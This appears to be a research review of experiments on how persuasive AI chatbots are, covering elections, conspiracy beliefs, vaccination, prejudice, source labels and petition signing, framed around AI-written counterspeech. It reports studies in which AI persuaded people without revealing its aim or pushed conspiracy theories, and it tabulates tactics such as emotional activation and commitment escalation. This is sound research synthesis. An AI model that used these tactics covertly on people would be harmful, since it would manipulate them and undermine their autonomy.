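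For single messages, a more capable model brings little benefit beyond a certain point. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) showed 25,982 Americans messages of 150 to 250 words from 24 models. A model of average size moved attitudes by 5.8 percentage points. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the leading models at the time, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop. The best-fitting curve implied that a model ten times the size the researchers assumed for the two leading models would move attitudes by less than 1 percentage point more than they did.

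The smallest models did badly because they often wrote garbled text, wandered off the subject or argued for the wrong side. Hackenburg and colleagues scored each model on whether it avoided these failures, and once they took that score into account, size no longer predicted persuasion. The leading models already had perfect scores. None of the models had special training in persuasion, so the results do not show that single messages are already as persuasive as they can be. They do suggest that someone who needs one competent paragraph would gain little by paying for the largest model.

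### What a short reply leaves out

A typical reply to a hateful post might be 30 or 40 words long, which is enough for one factual claim at the constrained AI's rate of one per 29 words. The AI gets a second turn only if the poster answers. The AI lost its lead over coached debaters when its messages averaged 55 words, even though it still had six turns. These experiments therefore give no reason to expect a single short reply from an AI to persuade better than one from a competent human writer.

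They also don't show how large the effect of such a reply would be. The shortest single messages the researchers tested on American or British policy opinions were about 150 words long, and we can't assume that a 35-word reply would have a fixed share of their effect. Message length did not predict persuasion in the experiment with 24 models, but nearly all the messages were close to 200 words, so we can infer little from it about much shorter ones.

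The right fact might be enough on its own. Costello and colleagues' single message worked well when the model knew why the person held the belief, and a reply written for a particular post can at least answer the claim in that post. But the participants in that study had explained their reasons in full and had agreed to read the answer. A post that blames immigrants for high rents may reveal very little about why its author thinks so.

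A short reply can also work without changing a belief. For example, "People here manage to argue about rents without insults" reminds the poster of a norm he may already accept, without any evidence about housing or any request that he think differently about immigrants. Such a reminder doesn't need many factual claims. Experiments on opinions about policy or conspiracy theories cannot show whether these reminders work. There is some evidence that facts matter less for behaviour than for attitudes. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the least effective at getting people to sign.

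## Which subjects and which listeners

Most of the experiments on conversation and facts dealt with government policy, on which many people don't have firm opinions. Researchers have also tested AI persuasion on elections, conspiracy theories, vaccination and prejudice. The measured effects range from one or two points to more than 13 on a 100-point scale. Some of that variation comes from the subject, and some from what the AI was compared with.

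### Elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran experiments before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). Voters chatted with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Before and after the conversation, they rated their preference on a scale from 0 (firmly for one candidate) to 100 (firmly for the other).

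In the American experiment, 2,306 people talked with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Afterwards, the two groups' candidate preferences differed by 2.9 points, after adjusting for their initial preferences. The difference was 10.0 points in Canada, where the AI supported Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and 9.9 in Poland, where it supported Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. The share of Canadians who said they would vote for Carney was also 8.4 percentage points higher after a chat with the pro-Carney AI than after one with the pro-Poilievre AI.

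These gaps can't be compared directly with the earlier effects, because no group talked with a neutral chatbot. Each gap combines the effects of two AIs, one moving people up the scale and the other down. If a neutral chat would have left the Canadian average at 40, the two AIs might have left it at 45 and 35. The average effect of one AI is half the gap, even if one AI moved people more than the other. This average is about 5 points in Canada and Poland and 1.4 in the United States, compared with about 13 for AI on British policy.

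A fourth experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, used both kinds of comparison. Among 193 people without extreme views, those who heard the case for legalization ended up 22.7 points above those who heard the case against, an average of about 11 points per AI. For people with extreme views, Lin and colleagues used a control group instead. The AI moved strong opponents 14.8 points towards legalization and strong supporters 5.6 points away from it. There were only 99 strong opponents, so their true shift could plausibly be from 6 to 24 points.

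One likely reason the American presidential effect was so small is that Americans had already made up their minds. In a statistical model, Americans' preferences before the conversation and the version of the AI they talked with accounted for 94% of the variation in their preferences afterwards, compared with about 80% in Canada and Poland. Trump had already served a term as president, and a chatbot could tell few voters anything new about him. The Massachusetts result fits this explanation, since it shows that Americans can change their views a lot on a less familiar question.

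Exposure to a campaign can't be the whole explanation. According to Polskie Radio, the Polish conversations took place in the two weeks before the vote, when people had presumably heard most of the arguments.

The topics of conversation also differed. Half of the American conversations were about the candidates' personal qualities, while Canadians and Poles talked about the policy issue that mattered most to them. The conversations about personal qualities persuaded less, and the regression results imply an American gap of roughly 2.0 points for those and 3.8 for conversations about policy. Even the policy gap is well under half the size of the gaps in Canada and Poland.

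In both of the later experiments, telling the AI to argue without facts reduced the gap, from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 points in Poland.

### Conspiracy theories

AI persuasion has had larger effects on belief in conspiracy theories than in elections, although conspiracy theories might seem the harder target. Costello, Pennycook and Rand started this line of research in 2024 with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, and later work has repeated the basic result. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which chatbots also weakened other questionable beliefs. As noted earlier, a conversation with GPT-5.2 lowered confidence in the theory by 13.1 points.

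The design helps the AI in several ways. Participants choose a theory they already believe, so nearly all of them could come to believe it less. They also explain their reasons, and many of those reasons are claims about events that the AI can check and dispute. By contrast, a voter who loses an argument about tax can still prefer the same candidate because of immigration, party loyalty or dislike of the opponent.

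Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which language models also persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories, so being right may not explain why the AI succeeds here.

Hateful posts often contain a factual claim, such as an invented crime statistic. The conspiracy experiments are a reasonable guide to whether a long conversation could weaken belief in such a claim, but they did not measure whether people who gave up a false belief about a group came to dislike the group less.

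### Vaccination, and why the comparison matters

For *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The parents either had children who had not been vaccinated against HPV, a virus that causes cervical and other cancers, or were unsure whether their children had been. On average, they rated their likelihood of getting the child vaccinated within a year at 27 out of 100.

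The researchers randomly divided the parents into four groups. One received no message. Another spent at least three minutes reading about 600 to 700 words of official health information from their own country. The other two groups chatted with GPT-4o, also for at least three minutes. One version of the chatbot wrote in its usual style, and the other kept each message to three sentences or fewer. The researchers had given both versions the parent's main reason for not vaccinating.

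| Message | Effect compared with no message | Effect compared with official information |
|---|---|---|
| Official information | +13.5 | |
| Chatbot, usual style | +12.1 | −1.4 |
| Chatbot, short messages | +8.4 | −5.1 |

The usual chatbot raised intentions by 12 points, almost as much as AI moved opinions on British policy, but a web page with the official information raised them by about as much. Without the group that read that page, the result would have looked like a clear success for AI. The 1.4-point difference between the two could easily be due to chance, and the data are compatible with the chatbot being up to 3 points better or 6 points worse. The chatbot with short messages did worse than the official information by more than chance would readily explain.

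If a clinic sends parents nothing, either a chatbot or a leaflet could raise their intentions. But this evidence gives a clinic that already hands out a good leaflet no reason to replace it with a three-minute chat.

Chatbots have done better in other trials, and Sehgal and colleagues suggest that the design of those trials explains why. In an American trial, a GPT-4 chatbot raised HPV vaccination intentions more than an official brochure did, but parents spent much longer with the chatbot. In a Chinese trial run through schools, parents with two weeks of access to a chatbot were more likely to book or obtain the vaccine, but the comparison group got nothing. Sehgal and colleagues required the same minimum time in every group that received a message.

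The official leaflet may have done well because it was full of facts. The chatbot wrote about 820 words per conversation in its usual style and about 370 in its short style, so neither version could tell people much more than the leaflet could. This fits the evidence that much of AI's persuasive effect comes from the information it gives, though the trial did not directly vary the number of facts.

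Researchers testing AI-written counterspeech face the same choice of comparison. A reply tailored to a hateful post might work better than no reply but no better than a stock message, which takes almost no effort to send.

### Prejudice

The experiment closest to hate speech concerned attitudes to transgender people. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,877 American adults to a conversation with GPT-4o or to no conversation. Everyone answered a questionnaire beforehand about moral values such as care, fairness, loyalty and respect for authority, and the AI used the answers to choose its arguments. For example, it might tell someone who valued loyalty about families who had stood by a transgender relative, or cite medical associations to someone who valued authority.

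GPT-4o's instructions drew on deep canvassing. In doorstep experiments, human canvassers using this method had reduced prejudice for at least three months, but it had done worse than a plain prompt on British policy. The instructions were to avoid arguing, look for common ground and keep messages short. Conversations lasted about six exchanges.

Afterwards, participants rated how warmly they felt towards transgender people from 0 to 100. The conversation raised the rating by 4.1 points, after adjustment for how they had felt beforehand. It also increased support for legal protections and people's stated willingness to sign a petition, share messages or talk to friends in support of transgender rights. Effects on the four outcomes ranged from 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations. Most had shrunk considerably at a follow-up a week later.

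Uneven dropout makes the result harder to interpret. In the conversation group, 12.2% of people left before the end, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If the people who left felt 20 points colder towards transgender people than those who stayed, their departure alone would make the conversation group look about 2 points warmer than the control group.

Crabtree and colleagues knew how people felt at the start and corrected for it, which is one reason the adjusted effect is smaller than the raw difference of 5.2 points. The results also held up under several other corrections. But no starting measure can fully identify the people who left because the conversation annoyed them, and a backfire would be most likely among those people.

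Even taken at face value, the result is only indirect evidence about counterspeech. The sample was meant to resemble American adults in general, and most people in such a sample have never attacked a transgender person online. The behavioural questions covered only supportive actions, so someone could score zero on all of them without ever posting abuse. A person who feels 4 points warmer might also still post it.

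### The results side by side

All the outcomes in this table are on a scale from 0 to 100, with the effect in points.

| Subject | AI compared with | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| British policy | Non-political chat | Agreement with a policy | about 13 |
| US election | AI for the other candidate | Preference between candidates | 2.9 (1.4 per AI) |
| Canadian election | AI for the other candidate | Preference between candidates | 10.0 (5.0 per AI) |
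| Polish election | AI for the other candidate | Preference between candidates | 9.9 (5.0 per AI) |
| Conspiracy theories | Unrelated chat | Fall in confidence | 13.1 |
| HPV vaccination | No message | Likelihood of vaccinating | 12.1 |
| HPV vaccination | Official information | Likelihood of vaccinating | −1.4 |
| Transgender people | No conversation | Warmth | 4.1 |

The shared scale makes these numbers look more comparable than they are. Four points of warmth towards a group of people is not the same as four points of confidence in a theory, and nobody knows which is harder to bring about. The control groups also differ. A friendly chat, even about gardening, might improve people's mood and make them rate everyone more warmly. Comparing them with a control group that had an unrelated chat removes that influence, but comparing them with a group that had no conversation doesn't. The studies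 also used different models, countries and conversation lengths.

Still, apart from the comparison with official vaccine information, the lowest figures come from the American presidential election and from feelings about a social group. Both involve long-standing loyalties or dislikes that don't depend on any one fact. The highest come from policy, vaccination and conspiracy theories, where people may not have heard the relevant information. The pattern is tentative because there are so few studies, but it suggests that the 13-point effects are a poor basis for predicting how much AI could reduce hatred.

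### Listeners with room to move

Even on the same subject, some people are persuaded more than others. In the British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who agreed less with the policy beforehand. The lead was 8.7 pp for people at the 25th percentile of prior agreement (only a quarter of participants agreed less) and 3.7 pp for those at the 75th. Prior knowledge made less difference, with a lead of 7.0 pp among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 pp among those who knew more.

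Part of the first difference may just be arithmetic, because listeners who already agree have less room to move up the scale. Suppose that AI moves everyone a fifth of the way from their starting point to 100, the top of the scale, and that a human moves everyone a tenth of the way. A listener who starts at 30 rises by 14 points with the AI and 7 with the human, while one who starts at 70 rises by 6 and 3. The AI is twice as effective as the human with both listeners, but its lead is 7 points with the first and 3 with the second.

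These figures are differences between two effects, so they don't show whom AI persuades most. The same difference could come from quite different pairs of effects. In the invented cases below, only the differences match the real data.

| | AI's effect | Human's effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case A** | | | |
| Low prior agreement | 16.0 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| High prior agreement | 8.0 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
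| **Case B** | | | |
| Low prior agreement | 12.0 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| High prior agreement | 12.0 | 8.3 | 3.7 |

In case A, AI persuades sceptics twice as well as people who already agree. In case B, it persuades both groups equally, and its lead over humans is smaller among people who already agree because humans persuade them better than they persuade sceptics. A campaign choosing between AI and human volunteers could use AI's lead in either case, but to find out which listeners AI would persuade most, it would need AI's own effect on each group, shown in the first column.

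Other evidence suggests that AI's total effect is larger among people who disagree. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that *The Levers of Political Persuasion* estimated an effect of 16 points on average, and 26 among people who initially disagreed, for the most persuasive combination of settings. They also note that the American election chatbots had more effect on people who initially opposed the candidate the AI supported.

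In the British study, 48% of initial opponents of the policy who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group of persuaders. Some would have crossed the midpoint anyway when they answered a second time, so the 16.5-percentage-point difference between AI and humans is a better guide than the 48%.

There is less evidence about the effect of prior knowledge. People who know an issue well may have already heard the AI's arguments, which would reduce its total effect. Or human persuaders may do relatively better with informed listeners. We can't tell these explanations apart from the AI's lead over human persuaders alone.

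Most other characteristics have made little difference. In the British study, AI's lead was statistically clear in 45 of 49 subgroups. Sehgal and colleagues found no significant differences by demographics or prior beliefs, though their trial was much smaller. In exploratory analyses, Lin and colleagues found larger effects among Canadians who trusted AI more and smaller effects among older Poles.

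People who post hateful messages start far from the position a counterspeaker wants them to take, so they have plenty of room to move, and the results for opponents are mildly encouraging on that point. But that distance is only the most they could move, and they may move much less. Someone who opposes a change in housing policy may not have heard a good argument for it, whereas someone who despises immigrants may have heard many good arguments against that view and rejected them all.

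### When tailoring helps

Tailoring can mean choosing arguments based on a profile of the listener, with details such as age, party or moral values. It can also mean answering the reasons the listener has given. People often call both personalization, but only profiling requires personal data.

Evidence that tailoring messages to the reader makes them more persuasive is weak. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages with and without data about the reader. The messages persuaded people, but the targeted ones were not detectably more persuasive than the others. In the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, a message written to suit the reader's background had no clear advantage over a general one. In *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political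 persuasion*, Petrova (2026) likewise reports that highly customized messages worked no better than a single basic argument.

The main evidence that personalisation helps comes from Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. Their participants debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received basic personal information about them. GPT-4 clearly outperformed the human debaters when it had this information. Without the information, GPT-4's lead was smaller and could have been due to chance. This suggests that the information helped, but a clear lead in one condition and an unclear one in the other don't establish that the two conditions differ. Comparing GPT-4 directly with and without the information is a stricter test.

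Lin and colleagues tested the effect of personalization directly in Poland. With the standard AI, the gap between people who heard the case for one candidate and people who heard the case for the other was 9.9 points. Telling the AI not to personalize its arguments reduced the gap by only 1.6 points, though the margin of error is wide, and personalization could have added as much as 6 points or taken away 3. Forbidding the AI to use facts reduced the gap by 7.7 points.

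Personalization seemed to matter for one other outcome, stated intention to vote. The standard AI made Trzaskowski's supporters about 4 points more likely to say they would vote, while the version without personalization did not. This may well be chance, because the standard AI had no such effect on Nawrocki's supporters.

Crabtree and colleagues found that participants' attitudes changed more when the conversation matched their moral values more closely. The study had no comparison group that received unmatched arguments, so it could not separate the effect of matching from the effect of the conversation itself. People who were already warming to the AI may also have talked more about their values, which would have made those values easier to match.

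Answering a person's stated reasons seems more promising, because it provides the facts relevant to those reasons. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, a single message that did this kept most of the effect of a full conversation. That experiment had no untailored message for comparison, though, and in the vaccination trial, chatbots that had information about each parent's main objection did no better than a leaflet written for everybody. A good leaflet may already answer the few objections that most parents have.

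The content of the vaccination chats fits this pattern. Parents reported higher intentions to vaccinate after chats with more appeals to trusted experts and to the protection of other people, and lower intentions after chats with more listening and personal empathy. Sehgal and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect, since a chatbot probably shows more sympathy to a reluctant parent than to an agreeable one.

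So far, personal data has helped in one kind of debate and made no detectable difference in most other tests. This matters less for counterspeech, because someone replying to a stranger's post usually knows little about that person beyond the post itself.

### Who is missing

All of these studies depended on volunteers. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, and many came back for several conversations. The AI's lead was present in people's first sessions, so practice doesn't explain it. But the researchers point out that people who would not choose to have such conversations may respond differently. Participants in the election experiments took part knowing that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

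Even some volunteers dropped out. In the vaccination trial, 72 of the 648 parents assigned to a chatbot opened the survey but left before finishing the conversation and answering the main question. Only 9 of the 325 parents assigned to the official information left early. Across the whole trial, parents who did not finish were slightly more hesitant about vaccines than those who did.

Someone who has just posted abuse hasn't agreed to hear another view, isn't paid to read it and can close the app at once. They have also taken their position in public and may lose the approval of friends or followers if they change it, while a survey participant changes a rating that nobody else sees. If a survey has too few hostile people, researchers can partly correct for this by giving more weight to those who took part. This assumes that hostile people who join a study react like those who would never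 join one, which no survey experiment can test.

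## Whether it matters that the speaker is an AI

Readers may react to the source of an AI-written reply as well as its content. Studies often mix up who wrote a text, who the reader believes wrote it, and what the reader thinks of that writer. Suppose a campaign posts a language model's reply from an account called Anna. An AI wrote the reply, but the reader believes a woman called Anna did, and he may think she is a concerned neighbour or a paid activist.

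When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with elite debaters, participants did not learn whether their partner was a person, so the comparison varied only the actual author. To study the effect of believed authorship, researchers keep the text or the model the same and change the label. They can also keep the label the same and tell people something about the AI, such as that it is biased.

### The same argument under different labels

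Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. It rose by 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 more). Support rose by almost the same amount with the AI label as with no label.

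This rules out a large penalty for AI authorship but not a modest one. At the edge of the interval, the AI label would reduce the average change by about 30%. Older participants did respond 3.1 points less to the AI label than to the human one. The researchers also deliberately chose policies on which few people hold firm views.

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested whether labelling the model as an AI matters for firmer beliefs, such as conspiracy theories. GPT-4o argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that each had described. The study introduced the model to some participants as an AI and to others as an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor asking the model to write more like a human made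 a significant difference.

The comparison is weakened because an "expert" need not be human. In their comments afterwards, 45% of the "expert" group clearly described their partner as a person and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

A later experiment with a similar design, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. Each of 554 British and American participants with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines described a conspiracy theory about the pandemic, and Claude Sonnet 4 then argued against it over three rounds. Compared with an unrelated chat, the conversation lowered confidence in the theory by 7.9 points when participants believed they were talking to an AI, and by 13.8 points when they believed they were talking to a communication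 student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

The 5.9-point gap is probably an overestimate. The researchers dropped 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, leaving about 182 in the human-label group, but had no similar reason to drop anyone from the AI-label group. Including the doubters would shrink the gap to about 4 points if they had changed their minds as much as people in the AI-label group did, and to under 2 if they had not changed their minds at all. Still, the study makes it hard to conclude that labels never matter for factual arguments. Boissin and colleagues also cite a working paper in which AI-written corrections were more persuasive when they were labelled as coming from a human expert.

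Many older studies asked readers to judge labelled messages instead of measuring whether the messages changed their minds. In one study that Noels and colleagues describe, readers judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from an AI than when the same arguments were labelled as coming from a human. A low opinion of the source doesn't always reduce its influence, however. In another study, people thought less of an adviser's competence after learning it was an AI, but were just as willing to use or share its advice.

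### Arguing less with a machine

An AI label can also make arguments more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. Some believed their partner was a chatbot, and others believed it was another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and argued against the participant's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more.

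Tomaino attributes this to people seeing little point in arguing with something they think cannot change its mind. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than humans, and many described its position as hard-coded. Arguing back strengthens people's views because it makes them come up with reasons for what they already think. With an AI, people used words such as "but" and "however" less often and gave fewer reasons in defence of their position.

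Tomaino and his co-author also tested this explanation experimentally. The AI's advantage shrank when they told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. It disappeared when participants got a message they could not reply to. Tomaino's essay gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much the label matters even when it helps.

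People may also expect an AI to be fairer than an opponent. Stanford University (2025) describes work by Tormala and Lu in which people were more receptive to opposing messages when they believed the messages came from AI. They considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. Being receptive to a message may make people more likely to accept it, but it is not the same as accepting it.

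| Study | Format | Subject | Alternative to the AI label | More persuasive label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | One message | Little-discussed policies | Policy expert | No clear difference |
| Boissin and colleagues | Two-round chat | Conspiracy theories and other doubtful beliefs | "Expert" | No clear difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | Three-round chat | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | Human |
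| Tomaino | Conversation | Everyday opinions | Another participant | AI |
| Tomaino | One-way message | Everyday opinions | Another participant | AI advantage disappeared |

The idea that people argue less with an AI fits the result for single messages, where they can't reply, but it doesn't explain the two conspiracy studies. Boissin and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people used argumentative connecting words with a speaker labelled an AI and one labelled an expert. In the COVID-19 study, people reported looking for counterarguments slightly more, if anything, when the speaker was labelled an AI.

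The subject may explain part of the difference. People lose little by letting a chatbot win an argument about morning exercise, but those who distrust vaccines may care a great deal about winning. It also matters which human the AI is compared with. Another survey participant has no special knowledge of exercise, so an AI may seem better informed, but it is harder for an AI to seem better informed than a policy expert.

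Ballot and colleagues point to what people think of AI. Their participants rated the supposed AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and people who saw their partner as more neutral lost more confidence in the conspiracy theory. But participants gave these ratings after the conversation, and someone who has just changed his mind may decide that the other side was fair. Perceived neutrality could therefore be a result of persuasion as well as a cause.

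### Suspected bias and manipulation

Researchers can avoid this problem by changing people's opinion of the AI before the conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) did this in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* with 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed their misconception with GPT-4.1, which was instructed to argue truthfully for the consensus among economists.

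One group saw no warning beforehand. Another read a general warning that AI can be biased despite its designers' efforts. A third read that the model's training data leaned towards the opposing party, so Republicans read about left-leaning sources and Democrats about right-leaning ones. The fourth group read the same warning about training data, plus facts about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party.

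Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter partisan warning and by 0.86 points after the longer one, 28% less than without a warning. Among people who had strongly agreed with the misconception, 34% of those given no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22% of those given the longer partisan warning. DiGiuseppe and Robison report that the general warning had almost no effect.

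The loss may be greater than 28%, because agreement might have fallen somewhat even without persuasion, and no group had an unrelated chat to measure this. If it would have fallen by 0.2 points anyway, the longer warning cut the persuasive effect from 1.00 to 0.66, or by 34%, which still leaves most of the effect.

People who read the longer warning also wrote more, and more argumentatively, during the conversation, so they had not simply stopped listening. Tomaino found the reverse with exercise. The contrast suggests that people refrain from arguing with an AI only while they don't see it as an opponent.

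A more pointed general warning did work in Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Before a political conversation, some participants read a few sentences explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate". Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval from 37% to 60%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

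Telling people which side the AI would take made no detectable further difference. The warning did not significantly reduce general trust in AI, whereas the longer partisan warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment reduced it slightly.

One of the two general warnings described bias as a flaw that developers try to correct, while the other raised the possibility that someone had set the AI up to manipulate the reader. People may be more on guard when they suspect manipulation than when they suspect error. But the experiments also covered different subjects, and in *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory made no detectable difference. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs than for political attitudes.

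Some people think poorly of the AI even without a warning. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on transcripts from the original conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which some participants who resisted the chatbot treated it as naive or gullible. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." A person who thinks the AI is naive enough to trust whatever official sources report can dismiss any number of well-sourced claims.

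Counterspeech is likely to meet this kind of suspicion. A reply that objects to a hateful post clearly takes a side, so the poster may see the sender as an opponent whether the reply is labeled as coming from an AI or a person.

### Empathy from an AI

AI labels may matter more when a message offers sympathy than when it offers facts, because part of the value of sympathy is that somebody cares. Boissin and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Yin, Jia and Wakslak whose title states its findings: *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports a similar split between how people rate a message and whom they want to hear it from.

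Onlookers may care less whether the speaker is an AI. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) asked 556 people across four experiments to compare human and AI replies to someone else's personal experience. Participants rated the AI replies as more compassionate, even when they knew who had written each one. Any penalty for the AI label was therefore too small to cancel the advantage of the AI's text, at least among people who were not receiving the sympathy themselves. There could still have been a penalty, because the AI and human replies were different texts and better wording could have outweighed it.

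That difference could matter for counterspeech, which often addresses bystanders. But these studies measured whether people felt heard or found a reply compassionate, not whether anyone treated other people better afterwards.

Counterspeech also calls for a different kind of empathy. In the emotional-support studies, the reader receives sympathy for his own troubles, whereas an empathetic reply to a hateful post is usually meant to make him feel sympathy for the people he has attacked. An AI account could truthfully write "Some of the families you mean will read this tonight", but "It hurt me to read this" would mislead the reader because it implies that a person was hurt.

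### Which replies depend on the speaker

Gallegos and colleagues suggest that logical, fact-based text is credible regardless of its source, and that an AI label would weaken appeals that sound personal more. If this holds for counterspeech, a factual correction would work equally well from anyone, while the effect of empathy or social disapproval would depend on who expresses it. This would explain why labels made little difference in two of the experiments on factual arguments.

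The claim about facts is too strong, though. Human labels had an advantage in the COVID-19 study, and partisan warnings weakened truthful arguments about economics. Readers can follow an argument's logic on their own but can rarely check a statistic during a conversation. They have to trust the speaker to report it correctly and not to leave out figures that support the other side.

Orchinik and Rand tested a related prediction by randomly assigning the AI in their first experiment to use facts or emotional appeals. If facts persuade regardless of their source, a warning should have reduced persuasion less when the AI used facts. The warning's effect did not vary significantly across their 32 comparisons, but only two of those concerned facts and emotional appeals, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

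The table applies the hypothesis to the types of reply introduced earlier, with empathy split in two.

| Type of reply | Does the speaker matter? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of facts | Somewhat, mainly if the reader suspects bias | Survey experiments on policy, economics and conspiracy theories |
| Sympathy for the poster | Probably | Studies of emotional support, not of hateful posts |
| Sympathy for the people attacked | Mainly if the reply claims personal experience | Inference |
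| Warning of consequences | Probably little, since an employer can find the post whoever points it out | Inference |
| Appeal to norms | Probably, since a bot is not a member of the community | Inference |

The argument about norms is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it. "People here manage to argue about rents without insults" is partly a factual claim about a community, which a bot could report accurately. It also expresses disapproval, which may lower the poster's standing if it comes from a neighbour but perhaps not if it comes from a bot. Trials with human counterspeakers can show whether the speaker's status and group matter, but testing the effect of being an AI directly would require sending the same factual, empathetic and norm-based replies under both AI and human labels.

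Even without a label, readers guess whether an AI wrote a message. In the policy experiment, 39% of participants who saw no label thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (2025) found that people could easily tell AI-written counterspeech from human-written, and that the two differed in politeness and specificity. Newer models may be harder to spot. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) argues that a reply that seems artificial loses credibility and emotional force, and may annoy people who feel dismissed by an automated tool.

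A campaign could instead have volunteers check AI drafts and post them under their own names. The reader would then be right to think a real person disapproved of his post. But if the volunteers disclosed the AI's help, they might still lose some goodwill. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found an "AI penalty" in how people perceive communication, both when AI writes all of it and when it only assists.

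## From changed opinions to changed actions, and how long they last

Almost all the effects described so far are changes in questionnaire answers, usually measured right after people read a message or finished a chat. Counterspeech is meant to change what people post, and for more than a few hours. Researchers have now tested whether AI can get people to sign real petitions and give away real money, and several teams have followed up with participants weeks or months later.

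### Signing a petition

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues ran two petition experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. Each used eight real petitions, such as ones to protect trees, oppose facial recognition or let asylum seekers work. An AI tried to get participants to sign without revealing this aim, while a control group chatted with an AI about topics such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

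The 12.8 pp rise in signing mentioned earlier comes from the first experiment, in September 2025. In the second, in March 2026, the rise was 19.7 pp, or about one extra signature for every five conversations. The second experiment used two newer models, two new petitions and different instructions, so the larger effect has several possible causes.

The new instructions came from research on how to get people to act. The researchers tested seven strategies and a combined version in which the AI could use any or none of them.

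| Strategy | What the AI tries to do |
|---|---|
| Emotional activation | Arouse sympathy and outrage with vivid descriptions |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from small agreements to an explicit pledge |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing |
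| Issue information | Give facts and evidence about the problem |
| Impact information | Show what one person's action can achieve |
| Combined | Choose freely among the other seven |

The combined strategy raised signing the most, by 23.7 percentage points. Issue information, one of the best strategies for changing attitudes, raised it the least, but the effect was still large at 16.2 points.

The ranking is uncertain because each strategy had only about 1,000 participants. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 pp between the best and worst of eight equally good strategies. The actual gap of 7.5 pp is probably too large to be only chance, but the order of the strategies in the middle is weak evidence that one works better than another.

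This result may have occurred because people who already want to protect trees gain little from another fact about them. They may doubt that one signature matters, or intend to sign later and forget. Several of the other strategies address these obstacles directly.

### What the missing correlation means

In the first experiment, the effects on support and on signing were almost uncorrelated across the 15 combinations of model and instructions (r = 0.05). In the second, the correlation across the eight strategies was 0.18.

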